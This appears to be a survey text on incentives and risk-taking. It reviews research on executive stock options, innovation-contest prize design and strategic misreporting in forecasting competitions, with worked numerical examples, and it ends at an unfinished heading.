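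Ross (2004) named two opposing effects of stock options on risk-taking. The convexity effect encourages risk because the option limits the holder's losses. The magnification effect discourages it because the option ties more of the executive's wealth to the share price, which makes a risk-averse executive want the price to move less. Either effect can be stronger, so theory alone cannot determine whether granting options leads a risk-averse executive to take more risk.

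### Far below the strike

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a manager who can keep changing the risk of the assets until the option pays out. The manager ends up with

α(X − P)⁺ + K

where X is the final value of the assets, P is the strike, α is the number of options and K is cash pay plus outside wealth. The raised plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero.

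Her main result is that the manager's option finishes either deep in the money or deep out of it. Any final value below the strike pays the same as zero, so a manager who might finish slightly below it would do better to bet everything on finishing well above it. For the executive with outside wealth of 10 and a strike of 70, an even gamble between 70 and 130 was a bad idea at a price of 100. But if the executive can arrange any fair bet, they never want to finish between zero and 127. A 79% chance of about 127 and a 21% chance of zero also averages 100, and the executive values it as much as a certain 44.7, compared with 40 from playing safe.

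The table shows the best fair bet for the same executive as the assets lose value. Each bet ends at about 127 or at zero.

| Value of the assets now | Chance of reaching 127 | Standard deviation of the final value | As a share of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 52 | 52% |
| 60 | 47% | 63 | 106% |
| 20 | 16% | 46 | 231% |
| 5 | 4% | 25 | 494% |

As the value of the assets approaches zero, the executive puts a smaller amount at risk, but the assets shrink faster, so volatility as a percentage of their value keeps growing. Carpenter proves the same for the manager in her model, whose volatility rises without limit as asset value approaches zero. This is the closest the theory of options comes to a trailing competitor who gambles, and it agrees with the theory of contests because in both, further losses do not reduce the payoff.

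When the assets are worth far more than the strike price, the manager's behaviour approaches that of someone investing their own money. At values in between, the manager may take even less risk than that, because the option already magnifies every movement in the assets. The same magnification leads to Carpenter's counterintuitive result that a manager given more options reduces volatility. Suppose an executive with logarithmic utility has outside wealth of 40 and one option with a strike price of 80, and the asset price is 100. Playing safe leaves the executive with 60. An even gamble between prices of 60 and 140 leaves 40 or 100, which the executive values as much as a certain 63.2, so the executive gambles. With four options, playing safe leaves 120, while the same gamble leaves 40 or 280, which is equivalent to a certain 105.8, so the executive plays safe.

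The manager in Carpenter's model cannot be dismissed. Drechsler's 2014 paper, *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, considers hedge fund managers who can be. They earn a share of any rise in the fund above its previous peak, and investors dismiss them if it falls too far below that peak. As losses grow, managers cut risk if the dismissal rule is strict and their prospects elsewhere are poor, but take more risk if the rule is loose and their prospects are good. An executive whose options are worthless may therefore still be cautious for fear of dismissal, like a mutual fund manager near the dismissal line.

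Boards may be setting the strike price of executives' options too high. Dittmann and two co-authors used data on 1,707 chief executives to fit a model in which pay affects both effort and risk-taking. According to the model, companies should issue options in the money, with a strike price below the current share price. The standard practice of issuing them at the money makes more sense once the model includes taxes.

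### Riskier firms and larger grants

Two early empirical studies, Guay (1999) and Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), calculated the vega of each executive's options and found that companies run by executives with higher vega were riskier. Most later studies of this type agree, but Brick, Palmon and Wald (2012), for example, found lower share volatility where vega was higher.

Such a correlation could arise even if options did not change anyone's behavior. A board that sees many risky but valuable projects ahead may grant more options to encourage the executive to pursue them, and the company would have become riskier anyway. Bold executives may also seek out companies that pay in options. Volatility is also an input to the formula for vega, so the two measures are mathematically linked.

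Risk can also determine pay. In *Yesterday's Heroes*, Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman studied financial firms, whose bonuses and share awards many people blamed for the risks that led to the 2008 crisis. They argue that a risk-averse manager who must hold a stake in a riskier firm will demand higher total pay. They found that firms with more volatile share prices in the past tended to pay more, and current pay cannot have caused past volatility. A company with generous awards and a volatile share price may therefore be compensating its managers for bearing risk, without having encouraged them to create it.

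Studies of vega also usually hold constant the executive's delta, the increase in the value of the executive's shares and options when the share price rises by 1%. Because vega captures the convexity effect and delta captures the magnification effect, holding delta constant removes the force that might make an executive more cautious. Shue and Townsend point out that a board cannot hold delta constant in practice, since every additional at-the-money option raises both vega and delta.

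Outside events provide a better test. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, by Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, describes a study by Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn of companies that suddenly faced a larger risk of loss. The managers who reduced risk were those whose pay depended heavily on the share price but little on volatility, and whose options were further in the money. This matches the example of the executive whose options were 30 in the money and who preferred the safe price.

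### One accounting rule, three answers

The best-known natural experiment on option pay is a change in American accounting rules. Before 2005, a company could record an option's cost as the amount by which the share price exceeded the strike price on the day of the grant. For an at-the-money option this was zero, so the company in Hall's example would have recorded no expense for its $1 million grant. The new rule, FAS 123R, required companies to record the option's estimated value instead. A later estimate was that this could reduce reported earnings by between 5% and 86%. Companies then granted far fewer options, although the rule did not change what options were worth to executives or shareholders.

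Hayes and colleagues found that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points on average. The companies facing the largest accounting charges cut options most. The cuts were generally unrelated to how much a company stood to gain from risk-taking, as measured, for example, by its research spending. Vega fell significantly, but they found little sign that companies then reduced their risk or changed their investment and borrowing. They concluded that accounting was an important reason for the popularity of options, and that encouraging risk was generally not the main one.

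Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2015), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, studied hedging, which companies can change much faster. An oil producer hedges with financial contracts that fix the price of oil it has yet to sell. Using the 2003–2006 hedging records of American oil and gas exploration companies, they compared companies affected by the rule with companies that had no reason to react, because they either paid no options or already chose to record the full cost of options. Relative to these companies, the affected ones raised the share of production they hedged by 27 percentage points, from about 23% to about 50%, and their cash flow became much steadier.

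The researchers also checked whether the companies had lobbied for the new rule, because lobbying would have made the rule a poor experiment. Of 6,536 letters to the accounting standards board about the proposal, only one came from a company in their sample, and removing that company did not change the results.

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, compared 1,327 companies from many industries over 1999–2004 and 2006–2011. They treated a company as affected if its option costs per share before the rule were above the median. They used the volatility of a portfolio with the same mix of businesses as the company, instead of the volatility of the company's own shares. Suppose software shares have a volatility of 40%, food shares have a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.3. For a company with half its assets in software and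 half in food, the measure is 24.9%. If the company moves to one-fifth software and four-fifths food, the measure falls to 19.9%, whatever happens to the company's own share price.

By this measure, the risk of affected companies fell by 8.3 percentage points relative to the others, about a fifth of its previous average. Their spending on research, acquisitions and equipment did not change significantly, but they opened business lines in safer industries and closed riskier ones. Carline and colleagues argue that these choices were bad for shareholders because the new mix of industries had a lower ratio of market value to the accounting value of assets, a common measure of growth prospects. The ratio fell by 12% of its earlier average.

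The studies disagree partly because of what the researchers measured. A company can double its hedging quickly but needs years to change its lines of business, and both changes may be hard to detect in its share price, which also reflects news about the market and the industry. A company that moved into safer businesses while borrowing more could appear safer by Carline and colleagues' measure but no safer judging by its share price.

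The rule also changed other kinds of pay. Many companies replaced options with restricted stock, which executives receive outright if they stay long enough. Stock has no convexity, and it can make a risk-averse executive more cautious. Other companies used performance-vesting shares, which are similar to options because they pay nothing below a target and more above it. By 2008, nearly 40% of share-based awards had some performance condition. Shue and Townsend also object that the rule applied to all companies at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Bakke and colleagues come closest to answering this objection, since their comparison companies had little to change, but they studied only one industry over four years.

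The 8.3-point fall is puzzling because the affected companies went from being riskier than the rest to being safer. In a simple comparison of averages, they were 5.2 points riskier before the rule and 3.9 points safer afterwards, even though their chief executives still received more options and had higher vega. If vega explained the difference in risk, the gap should have narrowed without reversing. Changes in industries could explain some of the reversal, since technology companies granted many options and their shares were unusually volatile around 2000. Carline and colleagues report similar results when they compare each affected company with a similar one in the same industry, which makes this explanation less likely but leaves the reversal unexplained.

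### Grants that rise on schedule

Shue and Townsend found variation in option pay that was unrelated to what a company planned to do. Many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time. Under a fixed-value plan, the executive receives options worth the same amount, say $1 million, each year of the plan. Since pay generally rises over time, the value of the grant usually jumps when the next plan starts. Successive plans tend to have the same length, so an executive whose plans began in 1990 and 1992 can expect a jump in 1994.

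In years when Shue and Townsend predicted a new plan, the logarithm of the value of new options rose by 0.144 more than in other years, an increase of about 15%, and share volatility rose by 1.58 percentage points more. Dividing 0.0158 by 0.144 gives about 0.11, the change in volatility for each unit change in the logarithm of option value. A 10% increase in the value of new options therefore raises volatility by about 1.1 percentage points, or 3.8% of the median volatility of 29%.

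They predicted the dates of new plans from earlier plans, because an executive might renegotiate early for reasons connected with the company's risk. If new plans coincided with some other cycle, such as product launches, volatility would also rise in predicted years when option pay did not, but it rose only when option pay did. Predicted years also had no unusual number of product announcements, debts falling due or chief executive departures.

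Their other method compares fixed-value plans with fixed-number plans, in which the executive receives the same number of options each year. If the share price rises by 20%, a fixed number of new at-the-money options is worth 20% more, while the value of a fixed-value grant stays the same. A good year for the industry therefore raises the pay of executives on fixed-number plans for reasons outside their control. The two methods gave similar results, with a 10% increase in new options raising volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%.

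Debt explains about 45% of the increase in volatility, because it magnifies the effect on shareholders of changes in the value of the business. If a company worth 100 has debts of 30, its shares are worth 70, and a 10% fall in the value of the business costs shareholders 14% of their stake. With debts of 40, the same fall costs them 17%. Companies whose executives received more options borrowed more, but the estimated effects on investment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The rest of the increase must have come from decisions that the data do not identify.

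The effect was three to five times as large when new options made up a large part of an executive's total holding as when they made up a small part. This may be because executives who already hold many options have more wealth to protect, as Carpenter's result suggests. Shue and Townsend warn that their estimate applies to increases of roughly 10–15% and that very large grants could reduce risk-taking. Across large companies, volatility and borrowing stayed about level from 1992 to 2010, so other influences must have offset any increase caused by the growth in options.

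This is the strongest evidence that option pay makes executives take more risk. But it shows the effect of receiving more options, mostly at the money, and does not compare executives whose earlier options have become worthless with those whose options have done well. It therefore does not test the part of Carpenter's theory that most resembles gambling by a competitor who is behind.

### Share prices and promotions

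Options and contests reward different kinds of risk. Two division heads at an oil company might hold options and also be competing to become chief executive. If both divisions depend equally on the oil price, greater volatility in that price makes their options more valuable but doesn't affect which of them is ahead. To improve the odds of promotion, the one who is behind needs to take a risk that the other doesn't share, such as drilling in a new region.

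Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) found that executives with more vega took more systematic, or market-wide, risk but no more idiosyncratic risk, the kind that trailing funds take in Chen and colleagues' model. This pattern fits the payoff from options, but it does not always hold. Carline and colleagues found that both kinds of risk fell after the accounting rule.

Kini and Williams (2012) measured the prize in a promotion contest as the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the managers just below. They found that companies with wider gaps were riskier, spent more on research and borrowed more. Coles, Li and Wang (2018) studied a contest between companies, using the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the highest-paid chief executive in the industry. Wider gaps again went with more risk, especially where executives could change employers more easily.

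Both results are consistent with tournament theory, but Cheng and colleagues' argument applies here too. If riskier companies must pay their chief executives more, they may also have wider pay gaps. A whole company's volatility also doesn't identify which managers took more risk. Two rivals for promotion may both take more risk, as Hvide's equally matched contestants do, or only the one who is behind may. Distinguishing these cases would require records of each manager's standing before the promotion and of the risks in the part of the business they controlled.

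### Making executives pay for failure

A board can weaken the incentive to gamble with a clawback, a clause that lets the company recover pay it has already awarded. This gives the executive something to lose. If the executive with outside wealth of 10 and an at-the-money option with a strike of 100 also has 30 from last year's bonus, playing safe leaves 40. Without a clawback, an even gamble between share prices of 70 and 130 leaves 40 or 70, which the executive values as much as a certain 52.9, so the executive gambles. If the company can take back 20 of the bonus after a failure, the gamble leaves 20 or 70, which is worth only 37.4, and the executive plays safe.

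Clawbacks usually apply only when a company has to correct its accounts or an executive has broken the rules. An executive who takes an honest gamble and loses would normally keep the bonus, so the calculation above assumes a stricter clause than most companies use. A stricter clause could also lead to worse decisions. The executive in the example would turn down a project that raised the average share price, and Carline and colleagues found that companies whose executives lost much of their option pay moved into industries with poorer prospects.

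## Innovation contests and prize design

The sponsor of an innovation contest often hopes that contestants will gamble, whereas a board may worry that stock options will make its executives gamble too much. The sponsor needs only one good entry and can ignore the rest. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives two examples of such contests. In 1418 the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of constructing its dome, and it chose a design by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker, from more than a dozen entries. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its recommendation software, and 5,169 individuals and teams entered.

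### The best of many entries

Suppose the quality of entries follows a normal distribution and each entrant's luck is independent of the others'. The expected quality of the best of N entries is

average + b(N) × standard deviation

where b(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table compares careful entries, with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with bold ones, which average 45 with a standard deviation of 20.

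| Entrants | Expected best, careful entries | Expected best, bold entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 75.8 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 95.2 |

With ten entrants, a sponsor gains from added risk as long as each extra point of standard deviation lowers average quality by less than 1.54 points. With a hundred entrants, the threshold rises to 2.51 points.

The sponsor gains much less from extra entries if everyone tries the same thing. If the correlation between any two entries is 0.5, the expected best of ten entries is only 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 1.54, because luck that all entrants share doesn't help the sponsor find a better entry.

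### How many contestants to admit

Economists used to advise sponsors to limit the number of contestants, sometimes to two, because people work less when they have less chance of winning. Terwiesch and Xu argue in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008) that this advice suits a sales contest better than a research contest. A sales manager wants good results from everyone, while a research department would rather have a hundred bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ones.

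In their model, the quality of an entry depends on expertise, effort and luck. They call a contest an ideation project if everyone is equally expert and nobody knows what the sponsor will like, as in the design of a new ring binder. Each of n contestants chooses an effort e, at a cost of c per unit, which adds k·ln(e) to quality. Luck follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, and s measures its spread. With a single prize A, each contestant's effort in equilibrium is

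e = A·k·(n − 1) / (s·c·n²)

and the best entry has an expected quality of

base quality + k·ln(e) + s·ln(n).

Effort falls as n rises, but the last term grows. The table uses a prize of 1, k = 1, s = 2, c = 0.01 and a base quality of 10.

| Contestants | Effort of each | Average quality | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 18.5 |

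In the largest contest, each person does 1/25 as much work as in the smallest, but the sponsor still gets its best result. Terwiesch and Xu show that a sponsor who uses only the best entry should open an ideation project to everyone and charge no entry fee. A sponsor who cares only about average quality should limit entry.

Open entry helps less in a trial-and-error project, where contestants run experiments and submit their best result. If the prize equals the cost of 100 experiments, two contestants run 25 each, for a total of 50, and ten run 9 each, for a total of 90. The total never reaches 100 however many enter, so most of the benefit comes from the first few contestants.

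Effort falls fastest as contestants join when a task involves no luck, such as converting a technical drawing to another format. Open entry to such a contest is worthwhile only if contestants' expertise varies enough for a larger field to contain a much better expert. A second prize may also help, because weaker contestants have little hope of winning the first. In ideation and trial-and-error projects, the sponsor does best to put all the money into first prize.

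Contestants in this model choose how hard to work or how many experiments to run, but not how risky their approach is, and no contestant is ever behind. The model explains why a sponsor benefits from variance but not which contestants will produce it.

### Evidence from programming contests

Boudreau and colleagues tested the effect of extra contestants with data from TopCoder, which ran regular programming contests. The 9,661 observations each cover one group's results on one of 645 problems set between 2001 and 2007. Contestants worked in virtual rooms of up to 20 people and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Each problem was worth fewer points the longer a contestant took, and code that failed the tests earned nothing.

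Nearly all rooms had 15 to 20 contestants. The number varied partly because some people registered but didn't appear. Nobody saw the problems in advance, so these absences had nothing to do with the problems. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for contestants' skill ratings.

Each additional contestant lowered a room's average score by about 5 points, from a typical average of 283. Going from 15 to 20 contestants therefore lowered the average by about 25 points, or 9%. Scores fell throughout the distribution, but the winning score fell less than the others.

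Adding contestants lowered the winning score on TopCoder's less uncertain problems and raised it on the more uncertain ones. It also reduced effort less on the more uncertain problems. TopCoder classified its problems by 16 areas of knowledge, and Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem that combined several areas as more uncertain because no standard method would solve it. In one single-area problem, contestants had to calculate how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another problem, about basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed.

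This supports Terwiesch and Xu's trade-off, but only over a narrow range of contest sizes. Comparing 15 contestants with 20 can't show whether a sponsor should admit two or a thousand. The number of knowledge areas a problem requires is also an indirect measure of uncertainty. Greater uncertainty should make the highest-rated contestant less likely to win, and that contestant was about 7% less likely to win for each extra area, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

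TopCoder's rules also gave trailing contestants a chance to gamble. After the programming phase, contestants could challenge a rival's code, gaining 50 points if they exposed an error and losing 25 if they did not. A challenge with a one-in-five chance of success loses 10 points on average, but a contestant who is 40 points behind and has no other way to catch up should make it. Boudreau and colleagues studied the number of rivals rather than contestants' standings, so they did not test whether trailing contestants made more challenges.

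### Firms that choose risky research

Research competition between companies often has no closing date. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the firm that is behind chooses a risky one. In Anderson and Cabral (2007), *Go for broke or play it safe?*, two players' choices affect the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Each player continuously earns a profit that rises with its position but stays within fixed limits. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

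The limits on profit help explain this. Suppose two firms share a profit of 100 a year, and a firm that is 20 steps behind earns 2.3. If it takes an even gamble between falling another 10 steps behind and catching up by 10, it will earn either 0.1 or 15.9, an average of 8.0. The leader's average falls from 97.7 to 92.0. The gamble helps the firm behind because it has almost nothing left to lose, and the leader has too little left to gain to benefit from the same risk. This holds even without a deadline or winner's prize. Anderson and Cabral also identify a condition under which both players choose risk.

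A trailing firm's gamble can be good for society as well. Suppose the leading firm's drug has a quality of 100. The trailing firm can make a similar drug of quality 90, or try a new approach that has a 20% chance of reaching 130 and otherwise produces nothing. The new approach averages only 26, but if patients take the best drug available, it raises the expected quality of the drug they take from 100 to 106. This ignores research costs, the lower prices that a second drug might bring, and any harm from failure. If a failure did 10 units of harm to other people, the expected harm would be 8, more than the gain of 6.

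The firm's incentive to gamble can also be too strong. If the new approach could reach only 101, the firm might still win most of the market while patients gained almost nothing. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026) finds a similar problem in patent races. A firm that makes a discovery a month before its rivals gets the whole patent, but society gets the discovery only a month sooner. In the model, firms choose how likely they are to succeed by each date, at a cost, and they make discoveries earlier than would be best for the firms and society together.

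### Rewarding the most moderate result

Other sponsors want reliable work from everyone, so gambling hurts them. In Hvide's model, contestants take too much risk and make too little effort under the usual rules. He proposes giving the highest prize for the most moderate output and shows that low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium.

One way to apply the idea is to set a target and pay whoever comes closest. Suppose the target is 100 units, and Anna and Ben each expect to sell 95 with a standard deviation of 10. Each has an even chance of winning. If Anna doubles her standard deviation, her chance falls to 32% because she is more likely to miss by a wide margin. If she keeps it at 10 but works less and averages 90, her chance falls to 40%, and if she works harder and averages 100, it rises to 54%.

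When the prize goes to the result closest to a target, exceptional work can lose. If the target is 100 units, Ben wins with 104 sales even if Anna sells 130. The sponsor must also know roughly what counts as a good result, because a target that is too low would reward people for holding back. Hvide suggests that his result may help explain workplace norms that promote mediocrity.

### Sharing the prize

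Awarding more prizes also discourages gambling, as Gaba and colleagues found. *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes* (Suzuki, 2010) shows that even a sponsor who wants a quick breakthrough may need to limit risk-taking. In its model, two people race to solve a problem, and each privately knows how long an established method would take them. Those who would be slow with that method try an untested one instead.

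Suppose a sponsor offers a prize to the first of two laboratories to solve a problem within a year. An established method takes 10 months. A new method has a 60% chance of taking 2 months, but otherwise takes 5 years. The sponsor would like the laboratories to use different methods, which would produce a solution in 5.2 months on average. But each laboratory is more likely to win with the new method, whichever method its rival uses. If both choose it, there is a 16% chance that both will take 5 years, and the average wait is 11.3 months, longer than the 10 months the established method takes.

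A second prize worth a tenth of the first solves the problem in this example. A laboratory whose rival is gambling then does better with the established method, because it wins first prize if the gamble fails and second prize if it succeeds. A laboratory whose rival is playing safe still prefers to gamble. But if the second prize were more than a fifth of the first, both would play safe and the sponsor would wait 10 months. Suzuki also considers a prize that sometimes depends on absolute performance rather than on who finishes first.

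Sharing the prize changes effort as well as risk. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied contests without luck, in which the highest effort wins, and found that unequal prizes discourage effort when each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose three people compete for a total prize of 1, and an effort of e costs e². They vary their efforts unpredictably because a rival could narrowly beat any fixed amount. With a single prize, the average effort is 0.50. If the top two each receive half, it rises to 0.56 because contestants put less into occasional extreme efforts. But the expected best effort falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

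The prize structure that produces the most effort can depend on how luck is distributed. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) analyses contests in which luck and effort together determine the ranking. With ten contestants, normally distributed luck and the same rising cost of effort, a single prize produces nine times as much effort as nine equal prizes from the same budget. If luck has a heavy tail, so that huge successes are fairly common, as in book sales, sharing the prize can produce more effort. The winner then often finishes so far ahead that a little more effort by anyone else could change who comes fifth but not who comes first. In extreme cases, the sponsor gets the most effort by paying everyone except the person in last place.

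### Punishing last place

A penalty for finishing last can discourage risk-taking. Suppose ten people have equal prospects and normally distributed luck. If Anna alone doubles her standard deviation, her chance of finishing first rises from 10% to 24%, and her chance of finishing last rises by the same amount. With a prize of $100 and no penalty, the extra risk raises her average winnings by $14. A $50 penalty for last place halves that gain, a $100 penalty removes it, and a $150 penalty makes the extra risk lose money on average.

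The penalty has the opposite effect on someone who is far behind. If Anna expects to finish two standard deviations below the others, she has a 67% chance of coming last. Doubling her standard deviation lowers that chance to 60%. The penalty therefore gives her another reason to gamble, as the threat of dismissal does for a fund manager near the bottom of the ranking.

Penalties are also hard to use when people can decline to compete. A firm can rank all its sales staff, but people enter innovation contests voluntarily, and the prospect of a fine would keep many away.

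### Handicaps

A handicap can offset the gap between contestants that makes them gamble. If Ben is 10 units better than Anna, the firm can add 10 units to her total. Each then wins half the time, however much risk either takes, so neither gains by adding risk. Both also have more reason to work, because near ties are more common. If the standard deviation of the difference in their luck is 10 units, a 10-unit gap reduces the value of extra effort by about 40%, and the handicap restores it. Lazear and Rosen showed that if a firm knows its workers' abilities in advance, it can set handicaps that let people of unequal ability compete efficiently.

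To set a handicap, the firm has to judge the gap accurately. If it gave Anna 15 units, Ben would be behind and would have a reason to gamble. Contestants may also hide their ability so that they get a better handicap. A handicap that cancels a lead earned earlier in the same contest would remove the reward for earning it. Handicaps also don't stop gambling when many equal contestants compete for a few prizes.

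### Prizes for the best result or the average

In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) study how a sponsor should divide a fixed budget among the finishing places. They use Seel and Strack's model, in which contestants choose when to stop gambling. More unequal prizes make contestants gamble for longer. The table applies their formulas to ten contestants who each start with 100 and take fair gambles.

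| Prize scheme | Expected best total | Expected fifth-best total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to first place | 526 | 22 | 100 |
| Top two share equally | 395 | 46 | 100 |
| Top seven share equally | 143 | 126 | 100 |

Nutz and Zhang find that a sponsor who wants the best possible fifth-placed contestant does slightly better by paying the top seven than by paying the top five. A sponsor who wants the best possible second-placed contestant does best by paying the top two equally.

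A single prize always produces a better top result than any other scheme, even if the gambles lose money on average. If the sponsor wants the best average result and totals tend to fall while contestants gamble, it should pay everyone except the last the same amount, so that they stop early. If totals tend to rise, a single prize also gives the best average result because it keeps contestants going for longer.

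### When contestants choose the whole distribution

Contestants in Nutz and Zhang's model can gamble but cannot work harder, and contestants who can do both may respond to prizes differently. In the contest between three people with an effort cost of e², sharing the prize raised average effort. The table shows what happens if those three contestants can also add any fair gamble to the result of their effort, as long as the total cannot fall below zero.

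| | Average result, one prize | Average result, top two share | Expected best, one prize | Expected best, top two share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Effort and fair gambles | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Splitting the prize money loses its advantage because contestants no longer have to vary their effort to be unpredictable. They can make a steady effort and rely on chance instead. Whitmeyer describes a more general finding by Kim and colleagues that, for a wide range of effort costs, no division of a given budget produces a higher average result than a single prize.

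In Whitmeyer's model, contestants choose the whole distribution of their results, and better results cost more. He shows that if cost rises less than in proportion to the result, more unequal prizes raise both the average result and the risk contestants take. A large prize makes them aim for outstanding results, which cost less relative to their quality. For example, suppose three people compete and cost rises with the square root of the result, so a result four times as good costs twice as much. The average result is then 35% higher with a single prize than with the same money split two to one between first and second place.

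In Whitmeyer's model, unlike in Hvide's, contestants produce more on average as they take more risk. The difference comes from what contestants can choose and what each choice requires of them. A sponsor therefore needs to know whether a risky approach replaces hard work or requires more of it.

### Choosing the ablest contestant

A firm that uses a contest to choose a manager cares about who wins rather than about the winning result. If Ben's ability adds 10 units more to his result than Anna's does to hers, and each result has a standard deviation of 5, Ben wins 92% of the time. If Anna raises her standard deviation to 20, he wins only 69% of the time. A full handicap would make both of them work harder, but it would lower Ben's chance of winning to 50%, so the firm could not tell from the outcome which of them is better. The table compares the rules by what the sponsor wants.

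| Rule | Best entry | Average performance | Selecting the ablest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Helps most on uncertain problems | Lowers effort | Brings in more able people, but luck may decide between them |
| One large prize | Usually the best choice | Helps if gambling pays on average or outstanding results are cheap to pursue | Encourages gambling, so luck matters more |
| Several equal prizes | Usually lowers the best result | Helps if gambles lose on average, or if luck is absent and extra effort grows costlier | Reduces gambling, but does not separate the winners |
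| Prize for the most moderate result | Rejects outstanding entries | Can produce low risk and high effort if the sponsor knows what to expect | May reject the ablest for doing too well |
| Penalty for last place | Discourages bold entries and may deter entrants | Reduces gambling, except by those already near the bottom | Helps if few contestants are far behind |
| Handicap | Encourages effort, but a weaker entry may win | Raises effort when abilities differ widely | Hides the difference in ability |

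## Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, entrants state probabilities for events such as elections or basketball games, and the organiser scores them when the results are known. Entrants can take a risk just by entering a different number, whereas in an innovation contest they have to build something different. Organisers usually want to learn what the entrants believe, or who forecasts best, and gambling makes both harder.

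### A score that rewards honesty

Suppose Anna believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The quadratic score, or Brier score, grades her report with the formula

S = 1 − (y − q)²

where q is the probability she reports and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what she can expect from different reports.

| Anna's report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average, at a 70% chance |
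|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. A proper scoring rule is any formula that, like this one, gives an honest report the best expected score.

An organiser who paid every forecaster in proportion to this score would get honest reports. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Organisers prefer to reward only the top scorers, since one large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency, gave the top 2% of its forecasters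 the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a conference.

### One event left

Suppose only one event remains, and Ben leads Anna by 0.05 points. Both believe it has a 70% chance of happening, and Ben reports 0.7. If Anna also reports 0.7, they earn the same score on it and she loses for certain. If she reports 0.9, her expected score falls by 0.04, but she gains 0.08 on Ben if the event happens, so she has a 70% chance of winning.

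| Ben's lead | Reports that could overtake him | Anna's best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above 0.80 or below 0.66 | 70% |
| 0.20 | Below about 0.54 | 30% |
| 0.50 | None | 0% |

If Ben leads by 0.20, Anna has to bet on the result she thinks less likely, which is that the event won't happen. If it does happen, she can gain at most 0.09 on him, too little to catch up.

Ben also has a reason to misreport. With a lead of 0.05, he can report 0.8 instead of 0.7, which worsens his expected score by 0.01. Anna then cannot catch him if the event happens, so her best chance of winning drops from 70% to 30%.

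Forecasters may also exaggerate when nobody is behind. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a single event with a 50% chance. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob is closest if the event happens and Charlie is closest if it doesn't. If she reports more than 0.9 or less than 0.1, she wins half the time.

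In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other. They found that such forecasters typically push their reports towards 0 or 1. If forecasters report 90% whenever they accurately judge an event to be 70% likely, those events will happen only 70% of the time, and the forecasters will look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

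Witkowski and colleagues cite a later paper by Lichtendahl and others, which found that in one common model a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all use the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight. More sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can use honest reports.

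### Leaders who hedge

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a much better forecaster can gain by moving their forecasts towards the others', even when a contest has many events. Organisers have often assumed that having many events removes this problem.

Suppose a contest has 100 events, and for each one Anna knows which result has a 70% chance. Her rivals don't know which results are likelier, so they report 0.5 every time and score exactly 75. If Anna honestly reports 0.7 for the likelier results, she averages 79 with a standard deviation of 1.8 and finishes ahead of her rivals 97.9% of the time. If she understates her confidence and reports 0.6, her average falls to 78, but the standard deviation halves and she finishes ahead 99.9% of the time.

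Real rivals might not stay at 0.5, though Monroe and colleagues prove that in a setting like this, the contestants cannot all be close to honest in equilibrium, however many events there are. But they also find that two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the results.

### Winning by luck

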